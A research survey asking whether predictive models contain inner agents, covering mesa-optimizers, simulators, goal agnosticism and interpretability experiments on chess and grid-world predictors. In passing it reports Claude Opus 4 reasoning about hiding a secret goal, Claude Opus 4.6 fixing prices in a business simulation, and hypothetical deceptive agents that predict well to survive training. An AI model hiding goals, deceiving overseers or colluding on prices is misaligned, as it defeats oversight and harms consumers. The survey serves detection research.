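# Experiments on whether predictive models contain inner agents

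## Predictors, characters and inner agents

A predictor is a model trained to assign probabilities to the next item in recorded data, such as the next word of a document or the next move of a game. For example, a neural network trained on records of chess games between people could take the first twenty moves of a game and give a probability for every move White might play next. Very different computations could produce good predictions. The network may have memorized which moves tend to follow which arrangements of pieces. It may infer from the earlier moves what sort of player White is and what this player wants, perhaps a quick attack or a safe draw. It may run an internal search that generates candidate moves, evaluates where each one leads and selects among them, which would help because strong players tend to find good moves. Or it may contain a process with an aim unrelated to White's,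 and predict accurately because accuracy happens to serve that aim.

A process of this last kind is an inner agent, which chooses outputs for their expected effect on a goal of its own. An inner agent seems far-fetched in a chess model but less so in a large language model, which learns in the same way from the writing of people with all sorts of goals. To predict that writing well, the language model has to capture a good deal of planning and scheming.

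### Training by prediction

Formally, as Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, puts it, a language model is a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) over the next token given the tokens before it. A token is a word or a piece of a word; in the chess case it can be a move. Training compares these probabilities with what the record actually contains. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which for a record of N tokens is

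L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁).

Suppose a game opens with the king's pawn and the record continues with two tokens, "e5" and "Nf3". The network gives "e5" a probability of 0.5 and then, with "e5" added to its input, gives "Nf3" a probability of 0.8. The two losses are −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 and −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22, and their mean is about 0.46. If the network had given both moves a probability of 1, the loss would have been zero. If it had given one of them a probability of 0.01, the loss on that token alone would have been about 4.6. Gradient descent, the training algorithm, changes the network's parameters in small steps that tend to lower this loss.

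Because the loss is logarithmic, it favors reproducing how people play, including their blunders, over playing well. If players in a given position trade queens 70% of the time and retreat 30% of the time, a network that gives the trade a probability of 0.7 has an expected loss of about 0.61. A network that gives it 0.99 has an expected loss of about 1.39, even if the trade is plainly the better move.

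The training data also fix what comes before each prediction. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher janus illustrates this with the sentence "The answer is a question", which yields four training examples. In the first, the context is "The" and the correct continuation is "answer"; in the second, the context is "The answer" and the correct continuation is "is". If the chess network predicts a bishop move but the player moved a rook, the next context contains the rook move, and the predicted bishop move does not appear in it. Training therefore does not reward a prediction for making later moves easier to predict. The model's outputs become part of its inputs only when someone uses the trained model to generate text, by sampling a token, appending it and running the model again.

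A language model that has had only this training is a base model. Developers usually then use examples and reinforcement to turn it into an assistant. This stage, called post-training, may change whether the model contains inner agents.

### Whose goal?

A goal that appears in a predictor's output may belong to the demonstrator, the character or the network, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish them.

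The demonstrator is the person, program or agent whose recorded behavior the model learns to predict. In the chess case, this is the human player, who wanted to win. Andreas treats the writers of a text corpus similarly, as people who have beliefs and desires, form intentions based on them, and produce utterances. The model is trained only on the utterances. But to continue the sentence "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that...", a person or a network needs some estimate of what else someone with this belief is likely to think. A model can therefore predict better by inferring the demonstrator's state of mind, even though no training example displays it.

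The character is the person or AI whose words or actions the model is currently predicting (some sources say "persona", and janus says "simulacrum"). The character is often also the demonstrator, but when a novelist writes a murderer's lines, the novelist is the demonstrator and the murderer is the character. A prompt can also produce a character with no demonstrator, such as a grandmaster who never lived. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. Continuing the story requires modeling the aims of Linda, David and the implied author. They consider it sensible to talk about Linda's and David's beliefs and goals, but much more doubtful to talk about the network that way.

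The network is the trained system that makes the predictions for every character. In a chess game it predicts White's move and then Black's, and White and Black want opposite things, so their goals cannot both be the network's. A network-level goal would shape the output whichever character the network predicts. Andreas makes a similar point about beliefs with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors accept one set of propositions, others accept a different set, and the rest accept both sets, even though they contradict each other. A good model of the encyclopedia has to keep each article consistent with what its probable author believes, but there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to believe any of the propositions.

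A network is goal-agnostic if it has no preferences about outcomes in the world, whatever its characters want. The term comes from Porby, an independent writer on alignment, whose *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* sets two conditions. First, a random sample of the system's behavior must have a negligible probability of being a dangerously capable optimizer with preferences about the world that resist correction. Second, the system must have no unconditional preferences about the external world, and any utility function it has must be defined only over the mapping from inputs to outputs. The first condition is needed to rule out systems such as a hypothetical machine with a switch that makes it either do nothing or seek the worst possible outcomes. This machine has no unconditional preference about the world, because its behavior depends on the switch, but it would still be dangerous.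 In a broad language model, the prompt acts as the switch, and very few prompts would select the harmful behavior. That is an empirical claim about the model, and the few prompts that do select the harmful behavior would still produce it.

Porby's *FAQ* also argues, against the objection that the distinction is idle, that two systems which agree on one task can behave very differently on other inputs. A goal-agnostic predictor that predicts a very strong player and a chess-maximizing machine can both beat a human at chess. The predicted player has something like preferences about the board, and these end with the game. A machine built only to minimize its chance of losing might find that the surest methods involve acting outside the game.

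### Learned optimizers and simulators

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known account of how a network could acquire a goal without anyone designing it to have one. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented within the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible parameters. If the network it finds is also an optimizer, that network is called a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is Greek for "below", by contrast with "meta"). Training has a base objective, here the prediction loss. The mesa-optimizer has a mesa-objective, the criterion it uses to choose among outputs, and nothing guarantees that the two objectives agree.

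Their example is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in a series of mazes where all the doors are red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training. They lead to different behavior only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, where the agent might skillfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and cannot be determined from its behavior. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; its human designer did the searching. This is the main reason good chess predictions don't establish whether the predictor is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean a whole network that implements an optimization process, and they explicitly exclude a subagent that has emerged inside the network. They assume that systems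 that search tend to have coherent objectives, but concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

The terms "mesa-optimizer" and "inner agent" therefore overlap but don't mean the same thing. A chess network that searches through moves to predict what White will play is running an optimization process, and many researchers would call it a mesa-optimizer. It contains an inner agent only if some process in it chooses outputs to advance a goal of its own. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) expect every competent predictor to be a mesa-optimizer "in some capacity", because it has to select which aspects of the world to use its limited computation on. A model can do that kind of planning solely to make better predictions.

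The contrasting view is that the predictor is a simulator. In *Simulators*, janus compares the network to the laws of physics and its characters to the things that move according to those laws. The laws govern both a person who wants to get rich and a rock, but have no goals of their own. A predictor can likewise simulate agents with any goals and any degree of competence up to the limit of its own ability, which janus calls the prediction orthogonality thesis. The case for this view rests largely on the training process. The actions recorded in the training data serve many incompatible goals, usually badly, and many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, are not steps toward anyone's goal. The loss also does not reward or penalize the network for the consequences of its outputs, so training gives it no incentive to form preferences about consequences.

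This argument shows that prediction training does not require an inner agent, but not that training excludes one, because the loss depends only on the output probabilities, and networks that work differently inside can produce the same ones. janus states the thesis only for networks that are "inner-aligned", meaning that they have taken on the prediction objective, and whether they have is the point in dispute. *Conditioning Predictive Models* accepts the orthogonality thesis and still lists nine things that a language model might be inside, from a loose collection of heuristics to a deceptive agent seeking power. An agent with an unrelated long-term goal could predict well in order to survive training. The paper considers this less likely for predictors than for systems trained on other objectives, because a network that already models the world needs very little extra machinery to aim at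 prediction, so an unrelated goal would make it only slightly simpler. It calls prediction the easiest inner alignment problem its authors know of, but this is a comparative claim, and inner alignment could still fail.

Whether a predictor contains an inner agent determines where the safety risk lies. If the predictor is goal-agnostic, harmful aims come from the characters, which people can shape through the training data and the prompt. Marks and colleagues argue that if the character accounts for all of an AI assistant's goal-directed behavior, then aligning the assistant comes down to giving that character safe intentions. If there is an inner agent, a pleasant character is weak evidence that the system is safe, since the agent might produce that character only as long as it served the agent's purposes. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a system may perform powerful optimization its programmers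 never intended, and that it may optimize for the wrong objective.

### Reading and changing activations

Different internal structures can produce the same behavior, so many experiments look at a network's activations, the numbers that its layers compute for a given input. The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a variable from these numbers. A researcher runs the chess network on many positions, records the activation vector h at one layer, and labels each position with the variable of interest, such as whether White is playing for a draw. The probe then learns weights w and a constant b such that σ(w·h + b) estimates the probability of that label, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its accuracy on new positions measures how well it can predict the variable from the activations. A probe on a language model can score well by memorizing which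 words go with which labels. Researchers therefore also train it on random labels, a control that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes, and distrust a probe that does nearly as well on those.

Even a sound probe shows only that information is present in a network's activations. Activations carry plenty of information that has no effect on the output. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a network that completes sequences of brackets can carry the depth of nesting in readable form but rely instead on the identity of the last open bracket. Failure to read a variable can also mislead. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes activations that influence a network's answer even though a linear probe can barely read the answer from them.

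Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out what it uses. Activation patching does this by overwriting some activations in one run with activations stored from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs both prompts, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with the activation at one layer and one word position copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference. If it stays at "Rome", the information that matters was elsewhere, and the experimenter tries other layers and positions.

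Steering changes activations while a model runs to change its behavior, usually by adding a vector that represents a trait or topic. In Andreas's encyclopedia, one could set the network's internal state to its average over articles by one type of author and see whether the text that follows fits the beliefs of that type of author. Steering can also check probes. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) treats high probe accuracy with little steering effect as a sign that the probe relies on an accidental pattern in the dataset.

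None of these methods can show by itself whose goal a variable describes. Suppose a probe detects "wants to win" in the chess network, and steering along the same direction makes the predicted moves more ambitious. Then the network represents a goal and uses it. But any good predictor of chess players needs an estimate of what White wants, and the probe may have found only that estimate. Evidence for an inner agent would require a goal that still shapes the output when the network predicts Black's moves, the moves of a player who is trying to lose, or a text with no player in it.

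## What each hypothesis predicts and what would count as evidence

Several kinds of chess network could represent "wants to win" and use that representation. Most positions in the debate are versions of four hypotheses about what such a network is doing.

According to the learned-patterns hypothesis, the network has learned which continuations tend to follow which contexts and does no planning. It predicts a queen sacrifice because players have sacrificed queens in similar positions, without working out what happens afterward. According to the predictive-planning hypothesis, the network does work out what happens after the sacrifice, but only to predict a player who is doing the same. A commentator can similarly calculate variations to guess a grandmaster's next move without caring who wins.

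According to the goal-directed-characters hypothesis, a character in a long text generated by the model may pursue a goal over many pages and find ways around obstacles, while the network that computes each word has no preference about the outcome. Marks and colleagues call this the operating-system view, and it is close to janus's picture of the predictor as a simulator.

Under the network-level-goal hypothesis, the network has such a preference. Marks and colleagues describe an extreme version, the shoggoth view, in which an alien agent plays the character and could in principle stop.

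These hypotheses can overlap. One network might rely on patterns for small talk, use search to play chess, and simulate goal-directed characters in fiction. For safety, the important distinction is between the hypothesis that the network as a whole has a goal and all the others.

| Hypothesis | Internal search | Change of character | Unfamiliar settings | Chances to influence the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
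| Learned patterns | None | Style and typical choices change | Competence fades as the setting departs from the training data; errors have no common aim | The output reflects them only where the records do |
| Predictive planning | Active when the text contains a planner | The search takes on the new character's goal and level of skill | Competence extends as far as the search does, and still serves the character's goal | They enter the forecast only as something the character might use |
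| Goal-directed characters | Possible but unnecessary, since a character can plan in the generated text | The goal changes with the character | The character keeps its goal if the network can still model it | The character uses them if such a person would |
| Network-level goal | Likely, with some evaluation by a standard no character holds | Part of the bias remains | The same bias reappears | The output exploits them even when no character would |

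The search column is the least useful for detecting an inner agent, because two of the goal-agnostic hypotheses allow search and a network could pursue its own goal through crude heuristics. Unfamiliar settings mainly test the learned-patterns hypothesis, but they may also distinguish a predictor from an agent it imitates. Porby guesses in *Using predictors in corrigible systems* (2023) that a predictor trained on a reinforcement-learning agent's outputs would tend to produce aimless nonsense where its training data gave no guidance, while the original agent would keep pursuing its goal. Researchers could test this with small models.

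Some possible systems fall between the rows. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn a lying version of Alice, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case neither character lies, because Bob really doesn't know the answer, but the switching is deceptive. Marks and colleagues call such a mechanism a router and regard it as only ambiguously agentic. An experimenter who examined Alice and Bob separately would miss the router.

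### The imitation confound

All four hypotheses predict that a good predictor of agents will produce agent-like output. If the records contain players who set traps or people who lie to keep their jobs, accurate continuations will contain such traps and lies. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. People scheme constantly, so their schemes appear in the training data, and a language model can presumably copy and generalize them as it does other strategic behavior.

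Marks and colleagues show that a model's output can be misleading about its goals. They began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, and left the goal blank. The model filled in "making paperclips" and went on to reason about keeping this hidden while giving a helpful answer. Paperclips are the stock example of a misaligned goal in writing about AI, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would have encouraged this goal. More likely, the network supplied the secret goal that an AI character in such a text would have. A network with some other hidden goal could have written the same words, so the transcript is very weak evidence about whether the network has a hidden goal.

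Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and her trainers took this as a compound word she had invented. Researchers collected many such anecdotes without asking what a more mundane explanation would predict. Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. He also proposed that the animals signed for things they liked more or less at random until the treat arrived. For example, one of Nim's longest sequences, at 16 signs, repeatedly demanded an orange.

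The comparison with Nim is useful, but the problem is harder with predictors. Terrace's mundane explanation implied that Nim's signing would lack grammar, so closer study of the signs could support it. The mundane explanation of a scheming language model is that it is imitating schemers, and good imitation would look convincing, so closer study of the same transcripts may not help. The experimenter has to find a situation in which imitation and a network-level goal lead to different outputs.

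### Early proposals

Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019) was an early attempt to design such situations. Four of its five main proposals concern agents trained by reinforcement learning, and the fifth, "zero-shot objectives", concerns language models. The experimenter has a language model act in an environment to optimize some reward, then uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer which reward function its behavior would serve. Next, the experimenter measures how coherent the inferred objective is and compares it with that of an agent trained directly on the reward. An extension repeats the test with the same environment written out as text in different ways. A stable goal should persist across the rewordings, whereas a collection of textual habits might not.

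Hubinger later added a simpler version, which was to test whether GPT-2, then a leading language model, could play chess or, given the rules, a game absent from its training data. He suggested that success would seem to imply that the model had learned some kind of optimization algorithm, perhaps minimax, which picks the move whose worst outcome is best.

Later models have in effect carried out the simpler version for chess. Networks trained only on records of games can play competently, and their contents are discussed in the next section. Language models also act for reward in much richer environments. Marks and colleagues mention Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon, and a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, asked to run a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with other sellers. These cases cover only the beginning of the original proposal, because they don't include recovering an objective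 and testing whether it is coherent across descriptions of the same task. The models have also had post-training, so a coherent objective might come from that stage and reveal little about prediction training.

Success at a game is also weak evidence that the model searches through possible moves, since learned patterns may be enough to play a familiar game well. Memorization is a poor explanation for success at a new game, but the model may consider its moves one by one in the text it writes. In that case, the search happens in the transcript, and the network need not carry out another one internally.

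Hubinger also asked whether an agent would learn to search if it had to predict the actions of a program that runs a hand-coded search in the same environment. For predictors, the closest later experiments train networks on the choices of planning programs and then examine the networks' activations. Evidence of search in those activations would support predictive planning over learned patterns, but it would not show whether the network had also acquired a goal.

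Two of the reinforcement-learning proposals carry over well to predictive models. In one, the agent can see its reward during training, and the experimenter displays a false reward at test time. An agent that keeps pursuing the old reward has stored its goal internally, while one that follows the new display reads its goal from the environment. A prompt plays a similar role for a language model, since a character's goal should change with the prompt and a network-level goal should not. In the other proposal, the agent can raise its reward in the next episode, though training is supposed to make it care only about the current one. Krueger and colleagues built a unit test for this incentive.

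### Goals in the text and goals in the model

Porby proposes a way to look for a network-level goal without first finding the mechanism behind it. The proposal distinguishes two places where instrumental behavior, meaning action taken to help bring about a later result, can appear. The first is the trajectory, which is the sequence of generated text. If the model continues a story about a burglar, the burglar may buy a crowbar in chapter one to use in chapter three, and an accurate predictor should produce this kind of behavior. The second is the model itself. The network would be acting instrumentally if it shifted its predictions to serve a goal of its own, for example by making the burglar duller so that later chapters were easier to predict.

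A perfectly calibrated predictor cannot make shifts of this kind. If burglars in such stories buy crowbars 20% of the time, the network must give the purchase a probability of 0.2, regardless of what the purchase would lead to. If the network acts on its own behalf, its probabilities must therefore be biased. The exception is a prediction that influences what it predicts. Several forecasts might then each come true if the network issued them, and it could choose among them without losing accuracy.

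Porby proposes measuring this by cutting many recorded sequences in half and having the model regenerate each second half token by token. The experimenter scores the original and regenerated versions with a reward function that represents a possible goal, compares the totals, and repeats this with other reward functions. In an invented example, 30% of a set of chess games ended in draws, but 45% of the model's continuations do. The network might be steering toward draws, or it might be bad at finishing won games and shuffle its pieces until the position repeats. Porby gives no threshold for suspicious divergence. The method also needs a reward function close to the network's actual goal, and nobody can test every possible one.

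Other versions use more information. An experimenter can sample many continuations from a single position to see whether the choice made there favors a particular outcome, or compare the model's probabilities with the true ones to see whether the errors favor tokens that would advance a given goal. The true probabilities are rarely known, so Porby suggests comparing a post-trained model with its base model. This can show what post-training changed, but the experimenter must assume that the base model had no goal, which is often the point in dispute.

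All these tests would miss a goal that never altered any output. Porby's *FAQ* accepts this and counts such a system as goal-agnostic, because the definition concerns behavior in all circumstances and leaves the implementation open. That is reasonable as a definition, but an experimenter can observe behavior in only some circumstances. Porby expected to find nothing in small models but thought the tests worth running because a positive result would be alarming. A null result is more reassuring the more likely the test was to detect a real goal.

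### Likelihood ratios

The value of a result depends on how much more probable it is under one hypothesis than under another. Bayes' rule says that

posterior odds = prior odds × P(result | hypothesis) / P(result | rival),

and the fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher gives a network-level goal a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, against a goal-agnostic predictor. An experiment then finds look-ahead, a representation of future steps that helps to determine the present one. The researcher thinks this finding had a probability of 0.9 if the network has a goal and 0.8 if it doesn't, because look-ahead also helps a predictor without a goal to predict anyone who plans. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, which raises the probability of a network-level goal from 10% to about 11%. Ten independent findings of this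 strength would multiply the odds by only about 3.2, and ten studies of similar networks would be far from independent.

In another experiment, characters with nothing in common, such as a chess player, a medieval nun and the anonymous author of a weather report, all shift their output toward the same outcome. If the researcher gives this result a probability of 0.5 under a network-level goal and 0.02 otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 25, and the probability of a network-level goal rises from 10% to about 74%.

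The weakest part of this estimate is the 0.02, because *ANIMASK* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that shared biases are so rare without a goal. The study froze 40 books and scripts partway through, had six language models play the characters from there, and compared each of 3,846 decisions with what the same model produced without the persona. The replayed stories drifted from the originals in a common direction, becoming flatter and cooler and leaving tensions unresolved. The characters stayed recognizable, though where a persona's choice differed from the model's default, the default was more cautious. The drift is a bias shared by unrelated characters, but a general habit of caution explains it without a goal. If such habits raise the 0.02 to 0.3, the ratio falls to about 1.7 and the probability ends up near 16%. To keep the larger ratio, the experiment needs a bias that ordinary habits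 would be unlikely to produce, such as one that changes direction when the same words lead to a different outcome.

A likelihood ratio also compares only the hypotheses put into it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to decide from behavior alone whether a system is better described as an agent, which acts to reach a goal, or as a device, which maps inputs to outputs. The test system is a triangle in a small grid world with four colored balloons as possible goals. Suppose the triangle takes ten steps straight up, each the only best move toward the red balloon and a poor move toward the others. The agent model averages over the four goals and over possible error rates, and assigns this path a probability of about 1/4 × 1/11 ≈ 0.023. The device model has to learn the rule "facing an empty cell after moving up, move up again" from the same ten steps, and assigns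 the path a probability of about 0.0035. With equal priors, the probability of "agent" is 0.023/(0.023 + 0.0035), or about 87%.

That figure concerns which description is more economical. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go at a high level even without the program's tree search. The network is entirely reactive, but it is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts well, while a mechanical description would be a huge list of weights. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that the method adopts Dennett's intentional stance, on which there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. Under all four hypotheses, a predictor of Go players might qualify as an "agent" based on its moves.

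### What a discriminating test needs

Using the base model as a control shows whether a bias existed before post-training. In Marks and colleagues' coin-flip experiment, the post-trained model favored one outcome, while its base model stayed near even odds. This difference doesn't establish that the model has a goal, because post-training can distort probabilities in many ways. Porby cites OpenAI's finding that post-training damaged GPT-4's calibration on a test of general knowledge, and considers this an unwanted side effect that does not confirm goal-seeking. If the suspected agent is in the base model itself, the control has to be the recorded data or another base model trained on different data.

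The experimenter also has to change the character, preferably to one with an opposed goal, and check that the change took effect. If the model ignores its instructions and keeps playing the same character, a persistent bias is little evidence of an inner agent. *ANIMASK* checked this by interviewing the characters within the story. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) used a classifier to identify which of 43 personas a language model had been assigned when it wrote a post or comment. The classifier was right 32.6% of the time, against 2.3% by chance, so the personas shaped the writing. Neither check rules out an influence common to all the personas, which the main experiment has to measure.

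Causal intervention connects the bias to something in the network. If researchers have altered a suspected goal representation while the model predicts White's moves, they should repeat the change while it predicts Black's moves or writes a recipe. Changing a goal of the whole network should push all these outputs toward the same result, whereas changing only an estimate of White's aims would affect at most what Black expects White to do.

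Finally, the researcher should state the prediction before the experiment, including what imitation alone would produce. Summerfield and colleagues blame the failure of the ape-language work partly on researchers who judged success informally, by knowing it when they saw it. A language model produces far more output than a chimpanzee did, so apparent successes are easier to find by that standard. Porby's method carries a similar risk because it allows so many candidate goals. A researcher who tests a hundred reward functions at the usual 5% threshold should expect about five to look suspicious even in a network with no goals.

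## Small predictors trained on the records of agents

Nobody knows exactly what the writers of a language model's training text wanted, so nobody can check the model's estimates of their goals. Small predictors avoid this problem. An experimenter can write programs that move across a grid toward chosen targets, then train a network on records of their steps that leave out the targets. The experimenter can then compare whatever a probe finds inside the network with the actual targets. Small networks also take little compute to train, so the experimenter can train many of them on different programs and see how the networks differ.

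Chess gives part of the same advantage. Researchers can't observe the players' intentions, but ratings measure the players' skill, and a short program can determine whether a bishop is pinned. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) treats networks trained on board-game records as a middle ground between synthetic data, where researchers know every feature the network ought to find, and natural language, where nobody has a full list of those features.

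### Subgoals in a grid world

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained predictors on records of agents that visit colored cells in a set order. Their simpler environment is a 7-by-7 grid with four walls and eight colored cells, numbered 0 to 7, in random places. The agent moves one square at a time, and the episode ends if it steps on the wrong color. Each subgoal is one of four fixed pairs of colors (0-1, 2-3, 4-5 and 6-7). A training task strings three subgoals together, such as 0-1, then 4-5, then 2-3. The records come from a program that computes the shortest path.

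In the other environment, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant has to reach colored areas by applying torque to its eight joints. The demonstrations come from an agent trained with reinforcement learning, which completes about 80% of the training tasks.

The records contain only what the agent observed and what it did. They include no rewards, task descriptions or subgoals. For each record, the network minimizes

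L = Σ [−ln p(aₜ | o₁ … oₜ) − λ ln p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁ … oₜ)],

where aₜ is the action at step t, oₜ is the observation, and λ sets how much the prediction of the next observation counts. This is the same kind of loss that language models minimize, with actions and observations in place of words.

After training, Kobayashi and colleagues froze the grid-world network and trained a linear probe at each layer to identify the demonstrator's current subgoal. The probe was right about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from the middle layers onward, compared with roughly 25% for guessing among four subgoals. Its accuracy is limited because it is tested at every step, including the first steps toward a new subgoal, when the path may still fit several of them. As a path unfolded, the probe assigned increasing probability to the correct subgoal. The network had learned to track the subgoal just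 from predicting one step at a time.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) finds a similar dependence on evidence in models built to infer an agent's goal from part of its path. When half to three-quarters of the path was visible, a model that based its guess on an explicit estimate of the agent's desires did noticeably better than the others. Once the whole path was visible, all the models did about equally well on agents absent from training, at least when a model could name five candidate goals.

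A probe can't show that the network uses the subgoal, so Kobayashi and colleagues also intervened. They added a controller, a matrix U that changes the activation vector e at one layer:

e ← e + Ue.

The experimenters trained a separate controller for each subgoal and kept the network's own parameters frozen. The controller for subgoal 2-3, for example, learned to improve the network's predictions of the next action whenever the demonstrator was heading for 2-3. This stage used the true subgoal labels and new records from demonstrators that were closer to optimal. At test time, they switched the controllers on and off in the order the task required.

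The grid-world test task was 0-1, 2-3, 4-5, 6-7, 0-1, 2-3. It was twice as long as any training task, and every transition in it was new. In the training tasks, for example, a demonstrator that had finished 0-1 went on to 4-5 or 6-7, never to 2-3. The frozen network solved the test task at a high rate when the controllers were switched on in the right order, and the ant network did the same with a new order of its own. Controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although the probe could still read the subgoal close to the output. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the network needs several layers to turn a subgoal into a particular movement, so a change near the output would come too late.

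Without controllers, the predictor completed such a task about once in a million attempts. It reproduced sequences like those in its records and did not combine subgoals in new ways. A predictor should do this, because no demonstrator in the records goes from 0-1 to 2-3.

The controllers might have learned the division into subgoals from their labels, so a further experiment removed the labels. A second network, the metacontroller, took as input the predictor's activations over a whole record, including later steps, and at each step either kept the current controller or switched to a new one. It switched almost exactly where the demonstrators changed subgoals. When Kobayashi and colleagues instead trained the predictor and metacontroller together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the beginning. This suggests that the earlier prediction training had organized the activations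 by subgoal.

The metacontroller's codes for subgoals were usable but unreliable. When Kobayashi and colleagues inserted the code for "go to blue" partway through the ant's route, the rate of reaching the goal rose from 23% to 36%. For a transition that never occurred in the records, it rose from 10% to 24%. Finally, they trained a policy by reinforcement to choose among the codes, rewarding it only for completing the whole sequence. The policy reached a high success rate on tasks where ordinary reinforcement of the predictor's actions had failed after a million episodes.

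| Part | What it learned from | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Records without goals or rewards | The ability to move toward each subgoal, and an estimate of the current one |
| Probe | True subgoal labels | A readout, with no effect on behavior |
| Subgoal controllers | True subgoal labels and more nearly optimal records | A way to select each subgoal; the experimenter chose the order |
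| Metacontroller | More nearly optimal records without labels, read with knowledge of what came next | Codes for the subgoals and the times to switch |
| Reinforced policy | A reward for completing the whole task | The order of the subgoals |

Only the reinforced policy was trained to bring about an outcome. The complete system pursues a twelve-color sequence that no demonstrator followed, but the predictor inside it is the same frozen network that almost never completed the sequence by itself.

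### Skill in chess predictors

Demonstrators also differ in how well they pursue their goals. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) was an early demonstration that a predictor can detect these differences from game records alone. Karvonen trained two networks, with 8 and 16 layers, to predict the next character in 16 million games from the website Lichess, each written as a string such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". He gave them neither the rules of chess nor the players' ratings. The larger network still made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

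Karvonen then trained a probe to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050 on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength. It was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer network, compared with 69.3% on a network of the same size with random weights. Guessing between two equally common classes would give 50%, so a probe can extract some of the information even from a random transformation of the moves, and training accounts for the increase from 69.3% to 90.5%.

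To steer the network, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations while the network played. The opponent was the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, and a draw counted as half a win.

| 16-layer network's win rate | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
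|---|---|---|---|
| Standard starting position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The comparison between the rows is more informative than the better-known result, the 2.6-fold gain after random moves. If the vector supplied chess ability that the network lacked, it should also have helped from the standard position, but there it added less than three points. Karvonen suggests that the network treats random opening moves as a sign of weak players and so predicts weak play. When he applied the skill probe to 4,000 games with random openings, it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. The probe was trained on ordinary games, so its classifications of these games call for some caution, but the steering result also supports his explanation. In a standard game, the network's estimate of the players' skill was already about average for its records, 1,690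 Elo. The network could not play that well, so raising the estimate further could do little.

Karvonen's network had to infer skill from the moves. Maia-2, a later network that predicts human moves on Lichess, is given both players' ratings, in eleven categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above. An experimenter can therefore show it one position, change only the rating, and look for changes inside the network. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) did this with more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. They wanted to know whether the network lost information about the position when it predicted weak players' moves, or had the same information and used it differently.

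The experiment covered 172 chess concepts, such as whether a knight is attacking two more valuable pieces at once, or whether a piece on a given square has more attackers than defenders. Linear probes on Maia-2's activations detected these concepts with an average accuracy of about 96%, and for a typical concept, accuracy varied across player ratings with a standard deviation of only 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest, so the activations changed somewhat with the rating but encoded the concepts in much the same way. Part of this stability may arise because Maia-2 processes the board through several layers before the rating has any influence.

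Jiao and colleagues then froze everything except the output layer, which turns the final activations into move probabilities and holds 8.2% of the parameters. They retrained this layer separately for each of 71 concepts, with the best move as the target. In the lowest rating band (below 1200), the network then chose the best move in 82.8% of positions, up from 14.4%. Layers retrained only on activations from the highest rating still reached 80.0% in the lowest band. So in most cases where the network had predicted the blunder, its final activations contained the information needed for the better move.

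They also tried to improve the moves without retraining the output layer. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then amplified the features most closely associated with each concept. This raised the figure in the lowest band to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%.

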